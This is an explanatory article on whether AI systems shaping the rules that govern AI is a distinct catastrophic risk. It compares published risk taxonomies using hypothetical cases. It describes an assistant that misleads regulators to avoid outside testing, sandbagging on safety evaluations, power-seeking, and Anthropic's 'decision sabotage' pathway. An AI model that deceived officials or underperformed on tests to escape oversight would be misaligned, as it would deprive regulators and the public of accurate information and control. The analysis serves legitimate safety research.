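# Is AI influence on AI governance a separate catastrophic risk or a form of misalignment?

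## How AI could shape the rules made for it, and what would make that a separate danger

AI governance is the body of laws, standards, company policies and oversight that determines how people build and use artificial intelligence. It includes the European Union's AI Act. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives two more examples, the Biden administration's rules for US federal agencies' own use of AI and a United Nations General Assembly resolution on trustworthy AI. Companies also write rules for themselves. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025 and noted that most such efforts remain voluntary.

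The people who make these rules read, summarise, calculate and draft, and AI systems can now do a good share of that work. An AI system can therefore affect the rules that will bind it, its successors and the company that built it. Researchers have noticed this possibility but given it little separate attention. For example, *Advanced AI Governance*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of the field's literature, lists AI's effects on the tools of law and governance as one line of research among many.

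It is unclear what kind of danger AI influence on AI governance poses. It could be a separate catastrophic pathway, meaning a causal chain that runs from some starting condition to mass death or a lasting loss of human control. It could be one of the ways a misaligned AI system, or people using AI, would gain power. It might only make other catastrophes more likely. Or it might be ordinary lobbying and bad advice with a new tool, and not need its own category. Most of the relevant writing is about AI and government in general, so applying it to the rules for AI usually requires an inference.

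### Channels of influence

The most obvious way AI could shape the rules made for it is through advice. An official might ask a chatbot what other countries require of AI developers, or have it summarize a stack of research in two pages. *Sci2Pol* (2025) describes testing and fine-tuning language models to turn scientific papers into briefs for policymakers. One of its briefs, on generative AI, argues that one-off rules such as disclosure and registration are poorly suited to a fast-changing technology, and that governments should prefer an "adaptive" system in which industry, academia and citizens all have roles. That may well be right, but an official who reads only the brief adopts its framing of the problem along with its facts.

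Drafting gives an AI system more direct influence, because its wording can end up in the rule. A duty that applies only to "powerful" models needs a threshold, and the first number proposed has a fair chance of staying in the final text. The same is largely true of definitions and exemptions, which few people outside the drafting team will read closely.

AI can also try to influence legislators, or the public they answer to. Bengio and colleagues define persuasion as communication that changes someone's beliefs without force or coercion, and manipulation as changing beliefs or behaviour without the person's full awareness. In an early demonstration, John Nay of Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics used a program that gave a language model the summary of a bill in the US Congress and a company's description of its business. The program asked the model whether the bill was relevant to the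 company and, if it was, had it draft a letter to the bill's sponsor arguing for changes. The sample letter Nay published is about drug prices, but the same program would run on a bill about AI.

Regulators also depend on evidence, which AI can produce. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) proposes choosing among AI policies by weighing how much harm each would prevent, what it would cost, and whether lay people want it enacted. Experts judge the cost, while simulations run with language models estimate the harm. An error in those simulations would change the policies' ranking even if no one had argued for a different one.

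Safety tests are a more direct case, since the system being tested generates the results. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now more often distinguish a test from real use. A model that performs below its ability in a test ("sandbagging") may escape a restriction it should have had. AI may also come to do the testing. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect that AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the cognitive labour in AI safety. If they are right, AI would presumably write much of the typical safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. A regulator may base a decision about release on that argument.

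Finally, an AI system might have some authority of its own inside a governing body, such as ranking incident reports or choosing which companies to inspect, and so would not need to persuade anyone. Bengio and colleagues use "passive loss of control" for the general condition in which over-reliance on AI for decisions undermines human control. A regulator that had handed its inspections over to AI would be a small instance. For rules about AI in particular, this is probably the most speculative of the five channels.

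### Accident, misuse, structure and some later terms

The division of AI risks into accident, misuse and structure comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). Most analysts at the time sorted harms into misuse and accident. Misuse meant people using AI unethically, for instance making fake video or audio for automated fraud. Accident meant a system behaving in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories tend to focus attention on the person or system that directly caused the harm, when the chain of causes is often much longer. They added a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes people's incentives and the environment in which they make decisions.

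Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to decide on mobilisation quickly and all at once, and on one reading, which historians still debate, this helped cause and widen the war. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

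Structural risk is harm that arises from incentives and interactions among many actors, rather than from a single faulty system or ill-intentioned user. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) gives the example of discrimination, which can emerge from the way models, data practices, institutional incentives and users' behaviour interact, even if none of them is a problem alone. Whittlestone and a co-author argue in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that structure is first of all a perspective, which can apply to accidents and misuse as well, so it should not be treated as a third category beside them. The fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, for example, looked like a failure of machine vision, but the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look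 worse than its competitors.

Much of the literature now uses the term "misalignment" where it once used "accidents", and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives misuse, misalignment and structural risk as common categories. Misalignment, broadly, is an AI system pursuing aims or showing dispositions that its developers or users did not want. Shah and colleagues give the example of a system that confidently gives answers that pass human checks but that it knows are wrong. Intent alignment is a narrower property. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that a system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what you want it to do. His stock example of the opposite is an AI that wants a future full of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. An assistant that sincerely tries to summarise a statute but misreads a clause is still aligned in this sense. Some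 of the disagreement over AI influence on its own rules arises because authors differ in how much they require of a system before calling it aligned.

Power-seeking means acquiring resources, influence or freedom from control because these help with almost any goal. For example, an agent might copy itself to a second server so that nobody can switch it off in the middle of a task. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which lists power-seeking behaviour separately from misalignment among the possible sources of loss of control. The separation makes sense because a model that flatters its users is misaligned without seeking power, and a model could also seek power on its owner's instructions.

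A risk factor is a condition that makes catastrophes more likely or more severe without being one itself. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, take the idea from the philosopher Toby Ord and use the standard example of a great-power war. Such a war might not end civilisation, but it could push the countries involved towards using or developing weapons that would.

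### A regulator and its assistant

In a hypothetical case, a national regulator must decide whether developers of powerful AI models have to let outside experts test each model before release. It has six staff, eight weeks and 3,000 responses to a public consultation. The staff rely on an AI assistant to sort the responses, estimate costs and draft a paper setting out the options. The company that sells the assistant also makes models that the rule would cover. The draft recommends that developers test their own models and publish a summary. The staff edit it lightly, and the regulator adopts the weaker rule.

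In case A, the assistant sought this result. During training it had acquired an aim that outside testers might discover and correct, so it inflated the estimated cost of outside testing and played down the responses that favoured testing. This is misalignment, and it is also power-seeking, because the assistant gains freedom from scrutiny.

In case B, the developer deliberately trained the assistant to favour self-testing whenever the subject came up. The assistant is doing what its developer wants but working against its customer, so whether it is aligned depends on whose wishes count. From here on, "misuse" means harm that a person or organisation deliberately causes with an AI system. Case B is misuse in this sense, but not under the definition that Shah and colleagues use, which covers only users who act against the developer's intent.

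In case C nobody intended the outcome. The assistant had learned from a great deal of text in which outside testing appears slow and expensive, its advice leaned the same way, and busy staff deferred to it. Bengio and colleagues call this deference automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny. Someone may still be at fault. In the discussion under Whittlestone's post, one commenter prefers the law's finer scale, which runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to true accident. A developer that sold the assistant to regulators and never checked whether its advice was slanted this way might well be negligent. Rohin Shah, the lead author of the DeepMind paper, proposes a stricter use of "structural" in a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. To him the word suggests that no particular person or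 organisation was in the wrong. By that standard, case C would not be structural if the developer was negligent.

In case D, the assistant was right to advise the weaker rule. Perhaps the country had no competent outside testers, and giving unqualified firms access to the models would have made theft easier. The assistant influenced the rule as much as in the other three cases, but the public is better off. Influence on AI governance is therefore not harmful in itself. Evidence that officials use AI, or even follow its advice, cannot establish a danger unless we also judge whether the advice was good.

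Cases A to C roughly match categories in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which sorts loss-of-control scenarios by whether AI systems actively undermine human control and, if so, whether anyone designed or instructed them to. In practice, all four cases could leave identical records, with the same draft, light edits and rule. It would take evidence about the inside of the assistant to tell A from C, and an independent view of the policy to tell C from D.

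Nothing catastrophic has happened yet in any of these cases, either. The weak rule leads to catastrophe only if some developer later releases a dangerous model that outside testers would have caught and stopped. In cases A to C, the AI's influence is at least a risk factor for catastrophe.

### Four tests of a distinct danger

Whether AI influence on AI governance is more than a risk factor depends on what "distinct" means, and people who disagree about the classification often mean different things by the word. The four tests below separate those meanings. The set is this reference's own, though some of the tests have precedents in the literature.

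**Cause.** Whether the causal chain begins with something other than a misaligned system or an ill-intentioned person depends on how far back one looks. Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticized the older categories for the same reason. Case A can be traced to the assistant's hidden aim or to the budget that left six people to read 3,000 responses.

Whether AI influence on regulation causes harm through a different mechanism from other AI catastrophes depends on how finely one sorts mechanisms. When AI helps someone build a weapon, it contributes to the damage directly. In the regulator's case, it removes a safeguard, and the damage comes later from another model, perhaps from another company. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists six mechanisms, including harm by design, AI failures and failures of human oversight. On that list, case B would probably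 fall under harm by design and case C under AI failures, failures of human oversight or both, though the path from tilted advice to weak rule is the same in both cases.

One way to judge whether this danger is separate is to ask whether the measures against known dangers would also address it. Shah and colleagues define their risk areas in this way, grouping pathways to harm that call for similar countermeasures, though they accept that real scenarios will often mix several areas. A measure against one danger can also worsen another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. In the regulator example, a technique that made assistants more faithful to their developers would help against case A but could make case B easier to arrange.

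One test of whether the danger is separate is whether it would remain if no AI system were misaligned and nobody misused one. Zwetsloot and Dafoe came close to this test when they pointed out that AI could harm society even without accidents or obvious misuse. Nay worries about a possible case closer to AI governance, in which AI lobbying gradually moves public policy away from what citizens want, with no strongly goal-directed AI behind it. He adds that law is the only democratically settled record of values from which AI systems could learn what not to do, and that AI influence on law would therefore corrupt the standard for aligning AI. He is writing about public law in general, but the worry seems even stronger for the laws that govern AI.

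The tests can give different results for a single case. Case A is not a separate risk when judged by its cause, because it starts with a misaligned system, and the removal test rules it out for the same reason. It is reasonable to call it separate when judged by its mechanism, since weakening a rule through advice is unlike most of what people fear from a misaligned AI. The result is mixed when judged by remedy, because better alignment would prevent the case, but so would a second opinion from people who had not used the assistant, which is a reform of the regulator's office.

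Case C gives different results. It passes the test of cause because no bad aim starts it, and it shares its mechanism with case A. The second opinion would help here too, but a search for hidden aims in the assistant would find none. The result of the removal test depends on how alignment is defined. If alignment means only that the system is trying to do what its user wants, the assistant in case C is aligned, and the danger remains in the imagined world without misalignment. Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines misalignment more broadly, as a propensity to act in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. The tilt could count as misalignment under that definition, and the danger would then disappear along with it.

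## Where published risk taxonomies put it

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) is a database of published lists of AI risks. Its March 2026 version covers 74 lists and 1,725 risks extracted from them. None of the eight lists in the table below has a main category for AI influence on AI governance, though one would expect some to include one if it were widely seen as a separate danger. Most have several categories that could each cover part of it, and the choice among them depends on what the list sorts risks by.

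### Lists that sort by cause

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts risks into four categories by cause. The cause is intentional in malicious use, where someone sets out to do harm with AI. It is structural in an AI race, where competition pushes companies and countries to release unsafe systems or hand control to them. Organisational risks are accidents that come from complicated systems and the organisations that build and run them. The fourth category, rogue AIs, covers systems that pursue goals against human interests, and it is the only one whose cause lies inside the AI.

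The regulator's assistant from the earlier example could fall into any of the four categories. In case A it had a hidden aim and misled the staff to protect it, which makes it a rogue AI on a small scale. In case B the developer had trained it to recommend that developers test their own models. That probably belongs under malicious use, where Hendrycks and colleagues discuss the concentration of power. They note that corporations have long lobbied to weaken laws that restrict them, and expect that a corporation in control of powerful AI could gain unprecedented control over politics and drown out citizens. They mean laws in general, but an AI company would presumably have most reason to weaken the laws on AI. "Malicious" is an odd word for some versions of case B, though, because a developer might train its assistant this way out of a sincere belief that outside testing wastes money, and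 wish nobody any harm.

Case C, where the slant was an accident and busy staff deferred to it, fits less well. The developer's failure to check for a slant looks like an organisational accident. The staff's deference is closer to what happens in an AI race, where people hand control to AI because they cannot keep up without it. But a regulator with six staff struggles to keep up because it is short of money, not because it has competitors.

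Hendrycks and colleagues describe links between the four categories. In one of their examples, a race leads a company to spend less on information security, one of its models leaks, and somebody misuses it. They also think that AI manipulation could undermine democracy and so make an irreversible totalitarian regime more likely. Another link bears directly on AI governance, because they warn that personalised disinformation could leave people without a shared picture of reality and so reduce humanity's ability to discuss how to mitigate existential risks from AI. This is a risk factor in the sense used earlier, since AI damages the debate about AI, and any catastrophe would come from some other danger that people then fail to deal with.

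*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists risk factors of this kind separately from its risk categories. It divides risks by who or what is primarily responsible: people (misuse), the AI system (misalignment), or many actors at once after society has come to depend on AI (systemic risk). Cases B, A and C, respectively, fit these categories fairly well, since the paper's definition of misuse explicitly includes corporations. The paper then lists "amplifiers", which make risks in every category more likely and more severe. These are race dynamics, accidents, corporate indifference, coordination failures and the unpredictability of AI progress.

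A weak rule on testing would act as an amplifier, since it makes a dangerous model more likely to get through, whatever made that model dangerous. So the regulator's case would appear twice in this scheme, under the cause of the slant and under its effect. That is probably compatible with Grey and Segerie's view, as they expect most real risks to combine several factors. But two people who agree on what happened can then classify AI influence on AI governance differently, one as a form of misalignment and the other as an amplifier.

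In the Google DeepMind paper, Shah and colleagues divide risks into four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Case A is misalignment. Case C could be a mistake, because the assistant estimated the cost poorly, or a structural risk, because the staff's workload made them rely on it. Case B has no clear place, because their definition of misuse leaves out developers. They may leave developers out because they group risks by countermeasure, and a developer's measures against misuse, such as monitoring its customers, would not stop the developer itself.

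The *International AI Safety Report* sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Case B would count as malicious use and case A as a malfunction. Case C could count as a systemic risk, but what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control describes it at least as well. On that reading, cases A and C both involve loss of control, though only case A involves an AI system with an aim of its own.

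### Lists that sort by what goes wrong

Slattery and colleagues classify every risk twice. The first classification, by origin, records whether a person or an AI system caused the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. It separates the three cases better than any other list. In case A an AI causes the outcome intentionally, in case B a person does, and in case C it results unintentionally from people and AI interacting. All three probably count as arising after deployment, although the problem begins in training.

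This classification has two drawbacks for this question. It doesn't record subject matter, so case A gets the same code as an AI that deliberately sabotages a power station. It also puts case C in a mixed category that includes risks whose cause the original list left unclear. About a fifth of the coded risks are in this category. Slattery and colleagues say that existing lists rarely theorise explicitly about how people and AI interact.

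The second classification sorts risks by hazard and harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Case A belongs under two of the subdomains. "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" covers misaligned systems, including those that use manipulation or deception to seek power, so it fits the assistant's aim and deceit. "Governance failure" covers regulation and oversight that do not keep pace with AI development, which is close to the weak rule that results. Neither description includes the possibility that a misaligned system could cause a governance failure.

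A third subdomain, on dangerous capabilities, comes closest to providing a link. It lists "political strategy" and persuasion, along with cyber-offence and weapons development, as capabilities that could cause mass harm through malicious people, misaligned systems or system failure. An AI system skilled at political strategy could use that skill to influence AI regulation, but the entry describes what a system can do without specifying a target.

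Cases B and C would also each fit several subdomains. Case B could go under influence at scale, which covers attempts to manipulate political processes, or under the centralisation of power. A slanted assistant would hardly count as influence at scale if one regulator's office used it, but it would if forty did. Case C could go under overreliance, the loss of human agency, or false information that an AI system produces inadvertently. The subdomains can overlap, so it is not an error for a risk to fit several. A more serious problem is that the repository does not capture interactions between risks, as Slattery and colleagues acknowledge. AI influence on AI governance is such an interaction, in which one problem with AI disables the safeguard against another.

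Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, reach a similar arrangement from a different set of papers. They screened 1,452 unique documents, kept 86, and drew from them 13 categories of large-scale risk. "Control" is the risk that AI systems act against human interests because of misalignment or loss of control. "Governance" is the risk that AI is too complex and changes too fast to govern effectively. "Power" and "democracy" are also separate categories. Case A would fall under control, case B under power, and case C under governance or perhaps democracy.

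They also list 50 sources of risk, including the ability to persuade, automation bias, deceptive alignment (a system that appears to share human goals during development but behaves differently once in use) and rapid development that outpaces regulation. AI shaping its own rules is not among the 13 categories or 50 sources, though a reader could describe the regulator's case by combining entries, for example with automation bias as the source and governance as the category. The taxonomy is a first version based on a rapid review, and Uuk and colleagues take no position on how plausible its entries are.

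### AI that is hard to govern and AI that influences its governors

The "governance" entries in these two taxonomies are about AI being hard to govern, which is a familiar problem with new technology. Laws take years to pass, officials know less than the companies they regulate, and the technology has changed by the time officials understand it. The same difficulty could arise with a technology that has no influence on how rules are written, such as a new class of pesticide.

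AI influence on AI governance, unlike the difficulty of governing AI, requires that the output or behaviour of AI systems affect what rule-makers decide. If no official, lobbyist or voter ever used AI in connection with AI policy, and no AI system could affect the results of its own safety tests, AI would still be hard to govern, but it would have no influence on the people governing it.

The two problems also produce different kinds of bad rule. When regulators fall behind, rules are usually missing or outdated, which critics can point out. Slanted advice can produce a rule that is prompt, current and well drafted, but wrong. In the regulator's case, the rule arrived on schedule, so a reviewer who checked only whether regulation was keeping pace would have found no problem.

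The remedies also differ, and can conflict. A regulator that cannot keep up will be tempted to use AI to read, calculate and draft faster. The regulator in the example relied on its assistant for that reason, and doing so eased the first problem but made the second possible. More staff would help with both, but only if the new staff did not all consult the same assistant.

A single entry for "governance failure" tends to hide this. Someone coding a risk such as "AI weakens regulation" would have little choice but to file it there, alongside problems like slow legislatures. The underlying literature also uses the word "governance" loosely. Slattery and colleagues discarded 87 entries that did not fit their definition of a risk. Their example is an earlier taxonomy that listed governance and regulation without describing how regulation was itself a risk.

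Some risks fall between AI influencing governance and AI being hard to govern. If thousands of people use AI to write to a regulator, the letters may overwhelm its staff even if every letter is honest and the letters disagree with one another. The AI output would then change how the regulator works without persuading anyone. This counts as influence on governance under a broad definition, but the regulator would experience it as AI being hard to govern.

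### Institutions as the thing harmed

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, lists this sort of overload as one of seven failure modes. It treats government as a loop in which citizens send in demands and information, institutions turn these into decisions, and the public learns of the decisions and responds. Each failure mode weakens some part of the loop.

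Two of them concern what people believe. "Belief homogenisation" means that public argument narrows when many people rely on a few similar models, and "belief reinforcement" means that an assistant hardens each person's views by agreeing with them. "Congested bureaucracy" is the overload just described. "Epistemic flood" is a related problem in public debate, where plausible material takes almost no effort to produce but a great deal to check. "Unauditable authority" means that AI makes too many decisions, too opaquely, for appeals and audits to handle. "Normative centralisation" means that a government that buys a model also gets the developer's values. The last, "power concentration", means that citizens' leverage weakens as AI replaces the work and cooperation that states used to need from them.

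Several of these could occur in the regulator's office. If regulators in many countries used assistants with the same accidental slant, case C would become belief homogenisation among officials. Normative centralisation would fall between B and C, with a developer that wrote and published general principles for its model without any particular regulator in mind. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that the model then does what its developer specified, so alignment has worked as intended.

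They call this whole class of risks distinct from, but complementary to, those in existing safety work on the behaviour of models and on loss of control. Their main reason is that the harm appears only in the aggregate. A safety test can catch one toxic answer, but it would find nothing wrong with any of a million polite and truthful submissions to an agency. They also argue that the failure modes relate to alignment in different ways:

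- Congested bureaucracy, epistemic flood and power concentration would persist however well aligned the models were, because cost and scale drive them.
- Belief homogenisation, belief reinforcement and normative centralisation are partly products of the methods that companies use to align their models.
- Unauditable authority would ease somewhat if researchers could verify that a model's stated reasons were its real ones.

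If this is right, at least the first group could pass the removal test, because the danger would remain without misaligned systems, and enough honest use could cause it without misuse. The evidence is uneven. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that all seven are already visible to some degree, but their main real example of a congested bureaucracy did not depend on AI. After the 2020 US election, activists flooded local election offices with requests for public records, and places such as Maricopa County, Arizona, had to move staff away from running elections. This shows that officials' attention is limited and that people will exploit the limit, but how much AI adds is still a forecast.

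Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use "distinct" to claim a distinct class of harm to institutions, which is a weaker claim than a separate route to mass death or permanent loss of control. Their draft is mostly about democratic institutions in general. Where it turns to AI governance, it argues that the dynamics it describes weaken the institutions that safety governance relies on, leaving society less able to coordinate against more advanced risks. Here, damage to institutions is again a risk factor for some other catastrophe. The draft also separates its subject from a sudden loss of control, but it describes its failure modes as specific mechanisms of gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI takes over people's roles.

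### Sudden and gradual loss of control

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) explicitly separates sudden from gradual loss of control. It covers six risks. Three are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control, which Chin chose because AI companies typically test for the capabilities behind them. The other three are gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. The paper traces each risk from a hazard through an event to a consequence. In the pathway for sudden loss of control, a superintelligent AI creates bioweapons and builds drones, and humanity goes extinct. In the gradual pathway, generally capable AI displaces human labour and people lose their autonomy, an outcome close to the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis.

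None of the six pathways, as Chin summarises them, involves the regulation of AI, but the same format would fit one that did. The hazard would be a slanted AI assistant in a regulator's office, the event would be the adoption of a weak rule, and the consequence would be the release of a dangerous model that nobody outside the company had tested. Harm to people would then require a second pathway, starting from that model.

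Chin also scores each risk on seven dimensions, including whether it is intentional, whether it involves one AI system or many, and whether the harm is a direct or second-order effect. Of the six risks, only geopolitical conflict is second-order. Case C resembles his gradual loss of control, which is unintentional and emerges from many interactions. Case A resembles his sudden loss of control only in that a single capable AI is responsible. Nothing sudden happens in Case A, and the harm is second-order. Case B is misuse, but it matches neither weapons nor cyberattacks.

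Each of the six risks has a different combination of scores, which was part of Chin's reason for including the last three. By that standard, AI influence on AI governance could qualify as a seventh, because none of the six has the same combination as case A (a capable AI causing harm indirectly by weakening a safeguard). But the standard is easy to meet. Six of the dimensions have two possible values and one has three, which allows 192 combinations even before counting risks that vary on some dimension. Very few of those combinations would deserve separate treatment from a policymaker.

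### The placements compared

The case placements in the table are inferences from each list's definitions.

| List | What it sorts by | Nearest entry to AI shaping its own rules | Case A: hidden aim | Case B: developer's design | Case C: accidental slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Cause | Corporate control of politics | Rogue AI | Malicious use | Organisational risk or AI race |
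| Grey and Segerie | Who or what is responsible | Systemic risks, or the amplifiers | Misalignment | Misuse | Systemic risk |
| Shah and colleagues | Countermeasure | Misalignment or structural risks | Misalignment | No clear place | Mistake or structural risk |
| Bengio and colleagues | Mainly cause | Loss of control, active or passive | Malfunction | Malicious use | Systemic risk or passive loss of control |
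| Slattery and colleagues, first classification | Actor, intent and timing | None, as it ignores subject matter | AI, intentional | Human, intentional | Interaction, unintentional |
| Slattery and colleagues, second classification | Hazard or harm | "Political strategy" as a dangerous capability | AI pursuing its own goals | Influence at scale or centralised power | Overreliance or loss of agency |
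| Uuk and colleagues | Harm, with sources listed separately | Governance | Control | Power | Governance or democracy |
| Chin | Scores on seven dimensions | Gradual loss of control | Sudden loss of control, loosely | No clear place | Gradual loss of control |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Part of government affected | Weakened institutions for governing AI | Unauditable authority, in part | Normative centralisation, loosely | Belief homogenisation |

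Much of the disagreement in the table arises because the taxonomies sort risks by different principles. Case A belongs under the assistant's hidden aim in a list organised by cause, under AI in one organised by actor, and could go under the weak rule in one organised by harm. All three placements describe the same event correctly.

A taxonomy that sorts risks by cause will always split AI influence on AI governance across categories, because the influence can begin with a scheming system, a self-interested company or a mistake. Sorting by harm is more likely to keep it in one category, since cases A, B and C all end in the same rule. A governance category is the obvious place for it, but the two taxonomies that have one define it in terms of AI moving too fast for its regulators. That definition leaves out what the three cases share, which is that AI systems themselves weakened the rules.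 A somewhat wider definition that covered such rules would include all three.

The lack of an existing category is weak evidence about the danger itself, partly because of what the two largest reviews excluded. Slattery and colleagues excluded documents about a single category of risk, so a paper devoted entirely to AI influence on regulation would not have qualified. Uuk and colleagues excluded blogs and websites, where much of the argument over accident, misuse and structure has taken place. The average framework in the repository also addresses only 8 of the 24 subdomains. A risk does not have to be a common concern to get an entry, since the welfare of AI systems has its own subdomain but appears in 3 percent of the frameworks.

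## The view that it is a form of misaligned power-seeking

On one view, AI influence on AI governance needs no category of its own because it is one of the ways a misaligned AI system would gain power. The argument starts with a capable system that acquires a goal its developers did not want. Rules and oversight limit how far the system can pursue that goal, since a tester might discover the goal and the developer might then retrain the system or switch it off. Weaker rules would remove some of these limits, which helps with almost any goal. The system therefore has a reason to influence regulation, just as it has a reason to acquire money or computing power.

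The underlying idea, which researchers call instrumental convergence, is that many of the same intermediate goals are useful for very different final goals. For example, outside testing threatens both the aim of making paperclips and the aim of raising one company's share price. The assistant in case A misled a regulator's staff to protect a hidden aim, and it did not need any view about regulation itself to do so.

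Influencing a rule has some advantages over more familiar ways of gaining power. A system that steals money or copies itself to another server risks discovery because nobody asked it to do either, whereas an assistant that advises a regulator on a rule is doing the job it was given. A rule can also cover many models for many years, while a system that cheats on one safety test has to cheat again on the next.

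Influencing AI rules also has disadvantages for a misaligned system, so the claim that it would serve "almost any goal" is too strong. Laws often take years, while developers replace their models within months, so a system may be out of use before the rule it influenced takes effect. In that case, it gains only if its goal extends beyond its replacement or if it expects its successors to share the goal. A weak rule would also loosen the limits on other AI systems, including any with competing goals. A system might even do better under a strict rule that held back its developer's rivals. The argument is therefore most convincing for systems with long-term goals, and it does not imply that a system would always seek weaker rules.

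### Carlsmith's premises and the evidence for them

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a detailed version of the general argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He considers AI systems that can make and carry out plans, understand what power would do for them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. His examples of such tasks include political strategy and persuasion. He then estimates the probability of six premises, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

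1. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build such systems (65 percent).
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use them (80 percent).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use (40 percent).
4. Some systems will seek power in unintended ways and do more than a trillion dollars of damage (65 percent).
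5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 percent).
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

Multiplying these gives about 5 percent, which Carlsmith later raised to more than 10 percent. He lists manipulating politics and weakening human institutions among the ways a system might seek power, alongside hacking and acquiring money. Influencing AI regulation would clearly belong on that list. A testing rule skewed by such influence would not do a trillion dollars of damage by itself, so it would not satisfy the fourth premise. It would matter more for the fifth, because whether power-seeking grows depends partly on whether people can notice and correct it, which testing rules help them do.

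Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, examined how well the evidence supports this kind of argument, focusing on the claims that some capable systems will develop misaligned goals and that some of those systems will seek power. Overall, she found the evidence "concerning but inconclusive".

The best evidence Hadshar found was for specification gaming, in which a system meets the literal terms of its objective without doing what its designers intended. OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to go round in circles, crashing and catching fire, because this scored more points than finishing the race. Specification gaming has also done harm outside games. A health-care algorithm used patients' predicted costs to estimate how ill they were. It rated Black patients as less sick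 than they were because hospitals had spent less on them. None of the examples was catastrophic, and Hadshar thought it was unclear whether the problem would become that severe.

The evidence was weaker for goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but diverges from it in use. The few known examples were open to interpretation. For power-seeking, Hadshar found strong conceptual arguments and some formal proofs, but no public example of a misaligned AI system seeking power. She also interviewed six researchers who work on existential risk from AI, but no sceptics. Several of the six said that examples from current systems were only a small part of their reasons for concern.

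The boat's goal lasted for one race, and it hid nothing. The regulator's assistant in Case A would need a goal that persists across many conversations, an understanding of how a rule would affect that goal, and enough skill to slant a policy paper without the staff noticing. Hadshar lists persistent goals and awareness of being an AI system among the preconditions of the argument. In 2023, one of the researchers she interviewed expected that the systems of the time were not yet goal-directed enough to show real power-seeking. AI systems have since become far more capable of long tasks, so the absence of examples then is now weak evidence.

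### Anthropic's "decision sabotage"

Anthropic includes a version of this danger in its assessments of misalignment. Its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2025) considers nine pathways by which its model Claude Opus 4 might contribute to a later catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. In the ninth, "Decision Sabotage within Major Governments", a model that can shape the information and ideas reaching important decision-makers uses that opportunity to influence government actions in ways that further its "affordances" (roughly, what it has the access and permission to do) or its other interests.

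The description covers all kinds of government decisions. Rules on AI seem an obvious example because they help determine what a model is allowed to do, but this is an inference.

Anthropic judged the total risk from all nine pathways to be very low but not negligible, and gave no numerical probability. Excluding the risk from its own internal use, it thought governments accounted for a large majority of the total. It considered the government pathway unlikely mainly because governments, and especially legislatures, adopt new technology too slowly for Opus 4 to reach enough officials to change their views, and because the model appeared to have no coherent goal that would lead it to try. Anthropic based its view that the model would not behave differently in government work on what it called "a few very lightweight assessments".

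Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 still included the pathway and reached the same overall judgement. But Anthropic now called governments' limited use of its models a moderate reassurance, no longer a strong one, and expected major governments to use Opus 4.6 "to a substantial degree". The assessment also assumes that no major government relies on a Claude model so heavily that the model greatly influences high-stakes decisions. Anthropic wrote that credible evidence of such reliance on any language model, in a major government where Claude is deployed, could undermine its argument.

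Anthropic's reasons are probably less reassuring for rules on AI than for government as a whole. In both reports, it rates the pathway as requiring frequent misaligned actions, because a model would have to steer many interactions with officials and their advisers. It relies heavily on this point, since a model that acted this way so often would need a consistent goal, and Anthropic found no sign of one. But in the earlier example, six people wrote the testing rule from one draft, and a model might need only a handful of misaligned actions to tilt that draft.

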